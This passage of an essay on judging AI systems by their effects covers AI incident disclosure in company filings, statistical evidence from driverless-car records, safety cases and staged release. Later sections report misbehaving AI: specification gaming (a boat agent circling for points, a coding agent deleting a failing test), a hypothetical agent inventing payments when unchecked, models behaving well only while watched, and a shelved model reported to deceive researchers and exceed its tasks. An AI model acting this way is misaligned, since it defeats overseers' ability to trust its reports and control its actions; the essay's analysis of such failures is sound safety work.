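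Only 1,901 incidents involved a listed company with filings both before and after the event. For half of these, no filing before or after the event mentioned that type of risk. Filings after the event covered the risk type for 67 percent of *system failures*, such as crashes, false answers and security breaches, but for only 2 percent of *social system harms*, which include political disinformation, concentrated power and damage to the supply of reliable news.

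In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot sent a student a message telling him to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already listed harmful content as a risk in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet did not mention that kind of harm in any filing before or afterwards.

The researchers argue that companies report a harm in their filings when someone can make them pay for it. A crash victim can sue, for example, but no single reader can do so over a weaker press. This explanation fits the results, but the study did not measure costs, so it cannot show whether the missing harms cost companies nothing or whether companies left those costs out. Omitting a risk is not necessarily illegal, since one incident may be trivial to investors in a very large company.

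The 2 percent figure also depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. They repeated the comparison with seven broad categories, and again counting a mention of any AI harm at all. The share of incidents that no filing covered changed as follows:

| What counted as a match | All incidents | System failures | Social system harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same one of 24 risk types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
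| The same one of seven broad categories | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

Allmendinger and colleagues defend the finer division because, under the broad one, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would count as disclosing damage to the news media. Their argument seems right, but the gap is much narrower on the other measures. Even the finer division is lenient toward companies. A Microsoft filing that said "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as covering the false answers its Bing chatbot later gave.

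Companies' disclosures bore little relation to their own records of harm. Most companies began to mention AI risks around the same time, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Of the 972 times a company first disclosed a type of risk, only 6 percent came within a year of an incident of that type involving the same company. Companies reported fewer than 2 percent of the matched incidents, and only about 1 percent led a company to revise a filing to mention the incident.

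### Intended use and misuse in the incident records

Incident records might also show how much harm comes from using systems as their makers intended. The study's coders had to label each incident as within the system's intended purpose, as defined in the EU AI Act, as misuse, or as unclear. For misuse, they also had to say who had misused the system. The paper reports no totals for these labels.

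The nearest figure is in its appendix, where the risk category "malicious actors and misuse" accounts for 43 percent of all 9,001 incidents but only 8 percent of the matched ones, largely because the records often list no company as the system's provider or deployer. The disclosure results therefore mainly cover companies' own systems going wrong, and include little about fraudsters who use them.

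The 43 percent figure also doesn't estimate how much harm comes from unintended use. The category covers deliberate wrongdoing, including mass surveillance with systems that may have been sold for that purpose. It excludes cases where people innocently rely on a system for something it was not made to do, which fall under "overreliance and unsafe use". The case of the man with chest pain would be counted there if a journalist had reported it.

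### Press records are not a count of harm

He would probably not be in the records. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that the databases miss harms that nobody reported and overrepresent incidents at large, English-speaking companies. Their matched sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which appears in more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

The databases don't all count the same thing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an incident as an event that has led to harm and a hazard as one that only could. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count both as incidents. The AI Incident Database invites people to submit events even when they doubt that the events qualify. That makes sense for a collection meant to help engineers avoid repeating mistakes, but it means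 that a rise in entries may reflect more harm, more AI use, more journalists covering the subject or keener volunteers. The databases can prove that a kind of harm happens, but as with injury reports for medical devices, nobody can turn the entries into rates without knowing how many people used each system.

### Who holds the evidence

Different organizations hold different parts of the evidence that would settle most of these questions. A provider has the conversations and knows when it changed the model. If it first released an update to a random 5% of its users, it also has a comparison group that no outside researcher could assemble. But it rarely knows what happened to the users afterwards. Hospitals, schools, employers and coroners have that information but usually have no record of what the software wrote.

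Providers have several reasons not to share their part of the evidence. Conversations are private, and users would rightly object if a company shared them. Competition makes companies secretive about how their systems work, and Vadlamani and colleagues add that it also rewards quick releases over careful evaluation. Evidence of harm can help a plaintiff, and a study of users' medical questions may even count as evidence of what the company intends, as the section on device law explained. Disclosure can also bring bad publicity. After OpenAI published its crisis figures, headlines linked suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, while companies that published nothing about their own users avoided such coverage.

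Many deployers have similar motives. A hospital that discovers its chatbot kept patients at home also learns that it is liable. Dai and colleagues note that an organisation collecting complaints about its own product can quietly narrow what it asks about or ignore the answers, whereas an outside body is independent but cannot change the product. The EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

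Publishing safety records and audit results can change how companies behave. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found fewer injuries at American mines after their operators had to include safety records in financial filings. They also cite a study in which AI companies reduced their systems' error gaps between groups after an independent audit named the companies. In both cases the public learned how often something had gone wrong, which they can't learn from the general warnings in most AI filings.

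Tracing the effects of the opening-hours chatbot would only require linking two sets of records. The company has records of when people asked about the heart clinic, and the hospital has records of when heart patients arrived and how ill they were. With patients' consent, or through an independent body allowed to see both sets, a researcher could match them and compare patients who had used the chatbot with those who had rung the switchboard. Neither the company nor the hospital currently has to allow this, and each might have to pay compensation because of what the researcher found.

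## Judging a system before its effects are known

If the company and the hospital linked their records, a researcher could estimate how many patients the chatbot had kept at home, but only after they had stayed there. The last premise of the argument for judging by effects is that observers can detect harm in time to act. That depends on how common the harm is, how fast the product spreads and whether anybody can undo the damage.

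Somebody has to decide whether to release a system before it has had any effects in use, which is one of van de Poel's reasons for not judging a technology by its realised value. A company can release a system and correct it later, but the system may hurt many people in the meantime. At one hospital, the chatbot kept six extra patients at home in a year. If 1,000 similar hospitals had installed it on the same day and taken three months to notice and fix the problem, about 1,500 patients would have wrongly stayed at home.

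Taking the chatbot down would protect later patients but would not help any who had already died. Some releases are also irreversible. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, cannot get them back once others have copied them. And if a model helped somebody make a biological weapon, an epidemic might be the first effect anyone observed.

### What a clean record proves

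Suppose that a system has run for some time without hurting anyone. How dangerous could it still be? Let *p* be the chance that a single use causes harm, and assume that it is the same for every use and that one use doesn't affect another. The chance of *n* uses in a row without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that would still leave a 5 percent chance of such a clean record satisfies:

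(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

According to the *rule of three*, after *n* uses of a system without harm, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate of harm is about 3/*n*. If a hospital's chatbot has answered 1,000 patients and none has died, the hospital can rule out only death rates above about three in 1,000. If the switchboard it replaced led to one death per 2,000 callers, the chatbot's record is still consistent with a death rate six times as high.

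The rule is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that drug regulators require the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and that it can make some of these side effects look more common than they are.

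Caution can do harm when people treat the upper limit on a risk as an estimate of it. A hospital that took an upper limit of three in 1,000 as its chatbot's actual death rate might go back to a switchboard that was more dangerous. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper about events that have not yet occurred, warns that such conservative figures can backfire when people use them in later decisions. It recommends combining the clean record with whatever else is known about the risk.

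The assumption that all uses are alike also matters. A thousand daytime conversations about parking are almost no evidence of how the system responds when a man with chest pain asks about the heart clinic at night. If the company replaces the model after 900 of the thousand conversations, only the last 100 are direct evidence about the new one.

### How many miles a driverless car needs

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles that Americans drove in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need this many miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher:

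3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million

A hundred self-driving cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. If they did so without a fatal crash, they would have shown, with 95 percent confidence, only that they were at least as safe as the average American driver. If their death rate were similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same fleet.

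A regulator who required 275 million miles without a death would usually reject a car that killed half as many people per mile as human drivers. Such a car would be expected to cause 1.5 deaths over that distance, so it would have only about a 22 percent chance of causing none.

Injuries and minor crashes are far more common, so the same calculation gives much shorter distances:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one needed to match it |
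|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |

People report about 70 injuries for every death on the road, so a fleet needs to drive only about one-seventieth as far to show that it matches human drivers on injuries as it does on deaths. In practice it needs to drive farther than that, because real cars crash, but the ratio is why observers can judge common harms years before rare ones. Kalra and Paddock point out that safety becomes harder to measure as the cars become safer.

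### Waymo's record

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven about that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anybody than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. The rates were 0.67 and 3.77 per million miles, or about 180 such crashes instead of about 1,020. Crashes that caused a serious injury or a death were 95 percent less frequent, with about three instead of 58.

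The distance is almost exactly the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but it does not show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Waymo's record includes deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man. The Waymo was not at fault, but the company counts crashes regardless of fault. The national death rate is also the wrong comparison, since it includes motorcycles and freeways, while Waymo's figures cover passenger cars on city streets. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it does not publish one.

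The evidence on injuries is much stronger and came much earlier. Waymo's researchers published a comparison with human drivers after 7.1 million miles, less than 3 percent of the present total. Outside researchers have since found similar results. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) adjusted for a difference in reporting, because companies must report even a light scrape by a driverless car, while human drivers often report nothing. They read the description of each incident and judged that a reasonable person would definitely or possibly have told the police about only 22 percent of them. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68 percent less often than human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a summary by IIHS, the insurers' institute where the three work, puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81 percent over about 50 million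 miles. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4 percent higher than human drivers'.

The human average in these comparisons includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober person in a new car would gain less from switching. Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and the totals combine many versions of the software. Yarin and Anand (2026) point out in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong for a passenger without the car hitting anything. Even so, an 82 percent reduction across five metropolitan areas is about as good as evidence from use gets for any AI system.

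Serious injuries also give some indication of deaths, because many of the same crashes cause both. Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the company's software in each driver's place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But neither method would reveal a new kind of fault, such as a software update that made every car in a city ignore red lights on the same morning.

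Waiting for better evidence can also cause harm. Waymo cites another RAND study, which used a model to compare releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. It found that the earlier release could prevent more harm. That is a strong reason not to demand proof about deaths before allowing any driverless cars, as long as decision-makers have some other grounds for thinking the cars are safe.

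### What an AI system is trying to do

The statistics are useful because a car's next million miles will probably be much like its last million. This is less true of an AI agent that can choose among many actions. Suppose two agents have each handled 1,000 invoices correctly while an accountant checked every payment. If the accountant stopped checking, one would keep paying the right suppliers, and the other would start inventing payments to raise its performance score. Their records are identical, and checking their work on another 1,000 invoices would not reveal the difference.

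Researchers in AI *alignment* therefore ask what a system is trying to do. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the American researcher Paul Christiano gave a widely used definition, under which an AI system A is aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he called this *intent alignment* and contrasted it with a system whose aims conflict with humanity's, such as one that wants a future full of paperclips.

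An aligned system can still do harm. Christiano compares such a system to a human assistant who is trying hard to do what her employer wants. She is still aligned with him if she buys apples because she wrongly believes he wants them, or if she lacks the skill to carry out his wishes. His wishes may also be bad. A system that faithfully helps a fraudster write phishing emails is aligned with the fraudster. Conversely, a misaligned system may be harmless because it is too weak to achieve its goals or because someone has limited what it can do. Alignment in this sense is therefore relevant to safety but distinct from it.

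Designers' intentions also matter because people need to know them to recognise *specification gaming*, in which a system satisfies the literal terms of its objective in a way its designers did not want. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by rewarding it for points. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly, hitting targets that kept reappearing. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players on average.

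The agent scored well and hurt nobody. It counts as a failure only because the researchers wanted it to race. The same is true of a coding agent that deletes a failing test so that the remaining tests pass. Customers might eventually suffer from the fault the test detected, but a reviewer who knows what the programmer wanted can recognise the problem the same day.

### The designer's intention and the system's own aims

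A designer's intention is separate from the system's own aims. The OpenAI researchers wanted a boat that raced but got an agent that pursued points. People can attribute an aim to a software agent, as Meadows did to her frog, when doing so predicts its choices in new situations. This need not imply that the agent is conscious.

A capable agent's own aims should predict its effects better than its designers' intentions do. OpenAI's rules prohibited flattery both before and after the GPT-4o update of April 2025, so the company's stated intention could not have predicted the change in the model's behavior. The model behaved differently because the training rewarded different things. A designer's intention is better evidence of what the designer will do next. A laboratory that wants its product to be safe is more likely to look for faults and fix them than one betting on deaths, as the malicious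 laboratory was.

A system's aims, however, are much harder to discover. Designers can at least state what they want, and they leave documents behind. A model's account of itself may be wrong, and a model trying to mislead its testers would have a reason to behave well while they watched. Researchers can set traps, such as leaving a password where an agent could misuse it. But by the rule of three, even 300 different traps without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 1 percent on similar traps, and they are even weaker evidence about situations that nobody thought to test.

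Aims also predict only the harm that results from a system's choices. The opening-hours chatbot was not trying to keep anyone at home, so a study of its aims would have found nothing wrong. It would have harmed the man with chest pain even if it had been perfectly aligned with the hospital. Aims matter more as a system gets more freedom to act, so testing them makes sense for an agent that can spend a company's money but is of little use for a timetable.

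### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI acted on evidence of this kind before the public had used GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays the Wall Street Journal's account that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at working without human help. That made the faults more serious, because an agent that works alone for hours has more chances to exceed its instructions before anybody notices.

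OpenAI presumably wanted this model to be honest as much as it did the models it released, so its intention could not distinguish them. The model had not been deployed, so there were no effects in use to compare either. The decision not to release it depended on how it behaved in tests, compared with what its developers and testers had asked it to do. The developers' intention still mattered as the standard for judging that behavior.

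Nobody knows how much harm the decision prevented. The model might have deceived thousands of customers, or its faults might have appeared only under the pressure of the tests. Release tests also miss things, as they did with the GPT-4o update, and they come too late to prevent harm during testing, such as the break-ins of that summer. But releasing a deceptive model would have been a worse mistake than shelving a harmless one. It could have hurt people who had no way of knowing that they should check its work, whereas shelving a harmless model would cost OpenAI sales and leave its users with an older model for a while.

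### Safety cases and staged release

Engineers in other fields have long had to approve things before their effects are known. One method they use is the *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Waymo uses one to decide whether a new version of its cars is ready for the road. It keeps this decision separate from its crash statistics, which it uses afterwards to check whether the approval process was sound.

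A safety case for the hospital's chatbot might begin with the claim that patients who need emergency care are no more likely to stay at home after using the chatbot than after ringing the switchboard. To support this claim, the company could show that every answer about opening hours includes a line telling people with chest pain to call an ambulance. It could also report a trial in which volunteers with invented symptoms read that line and acted on it. Finally, the company would list the assumptions that can be tested only once patients use the chatbot, for example that frightened patients read to the end of an answer. It would also specify what the hospital will measure and which results would lead the hospital to take the chatbot down.

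The company that wants to sell an AI system usually writes its safety case, so it may leave out whatever does not support that case. If the company never imagined that patients would use its medical chatbot to decide whether to see a doctor, a thorough safety case could still be useless because it would not address that use. Someone who gains nothing from the launch should look for these gaps.

Evidence about design also makes later evidence from use more informative. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. He argues that nobody would build an autonomous car without many precautions, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. Strong claims remain hard to prove, he writes, and confidence after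 a period of safe driving depends heavily on the confidence that was justified beforehand.

A simplified example shows how much. Suppose that a new car is either good, with 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with three. One company has strong evidence about its design, which leaves a 10 percent chance that the car is bad. Another has little evidence, and its chance is 50 percent. Bayes' rule gives the chance that each car is bad after it has driven some distance without a death:

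| Miles without a death | Strong design evidence | Weak design evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% |
| 10 million | 8% | 43% |
| 100 million | 0.6% | 5% |

After 10 million miles, the driving has hardly changed the estimated chance that either car is bad, so a regulator deciding then would rely almost entirely on the design evidence. After 100 million miles, most of the evidence comes from the driving, but the second car is still about eight times as likely as the first to be bad.

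A *staged release*, which starts with a small share of users, can serve as a rough trial. It also limits the damage while the company gathers evidence, provided the company expands the release only when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose an AI system will have ten million users and a fault hurts one user in 10,000 each week. A full release would hurt about 1,000 people in the first week. A release to 1 percent of users would hurt about ten, which may be enough for the company to notice the fault and stop the release.

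The method works less well for rare harms. If none of the first 100,000 users is harmed in a week, the weekly rate of harm could still be as high as three in 100,000 by the rule of three, which would mean up to 300 people hurt every week after the full release. Like any trial, the method can also miss harms that develop slowly or affect only later users. It does not protect against a harm so large that one occurrence is too many. For that, the company has to rely on what it knows about the system's capabilities and aims, and about the barriers around it.

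### Whether this evidence matters only as a prediction

Someone who judges AI systems by their effects can accept all of this. On this view, safety cases and alignment tests matter only because they predict effects. There would be no reason to care that a model deceived its testers if deception in tests never led to harm in use, just as there would be no reason to inspect brakes if worn ones stopped cars as well as new ones.

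This reply is right about safety, but it changes what judging by effects means. If predicted effects count as well as observed ones, so does anything that helps predict them, including the system's aims, its design and sometimes its designers' intentions. The principle then excludes only good intentions that don't affect what happens, and few people ever thought those made a product safe.

Blame depends partly on what a laboratory wanted, even when its system harms nobody, so the reply does not cover blame. It also does not fully explain specification gaming, since the boat that circled the lagoon was a failure even though it did no harm. A defender of the reply could answer that the boat mattered only as a warning about more powerful agents. That is probably why safety researchers still discuss it, but the failure also mattered to the researchers who built the boat, because they wanted one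 that could race.

The reply also sets a demanding standard for pre-release tests. If a test of honesty is worth running only because it predicts harm, somebody should check that it does. This is hard to check because a company that acts on its tests never releases the models that fail, so it never learns what they would have done. For this reason, GPT-6.1 Astra can't serve as evidence that OpenAI's tests work. The company could instead check whether, among the models it did release, those that deceived testers more often also misled more of their users.
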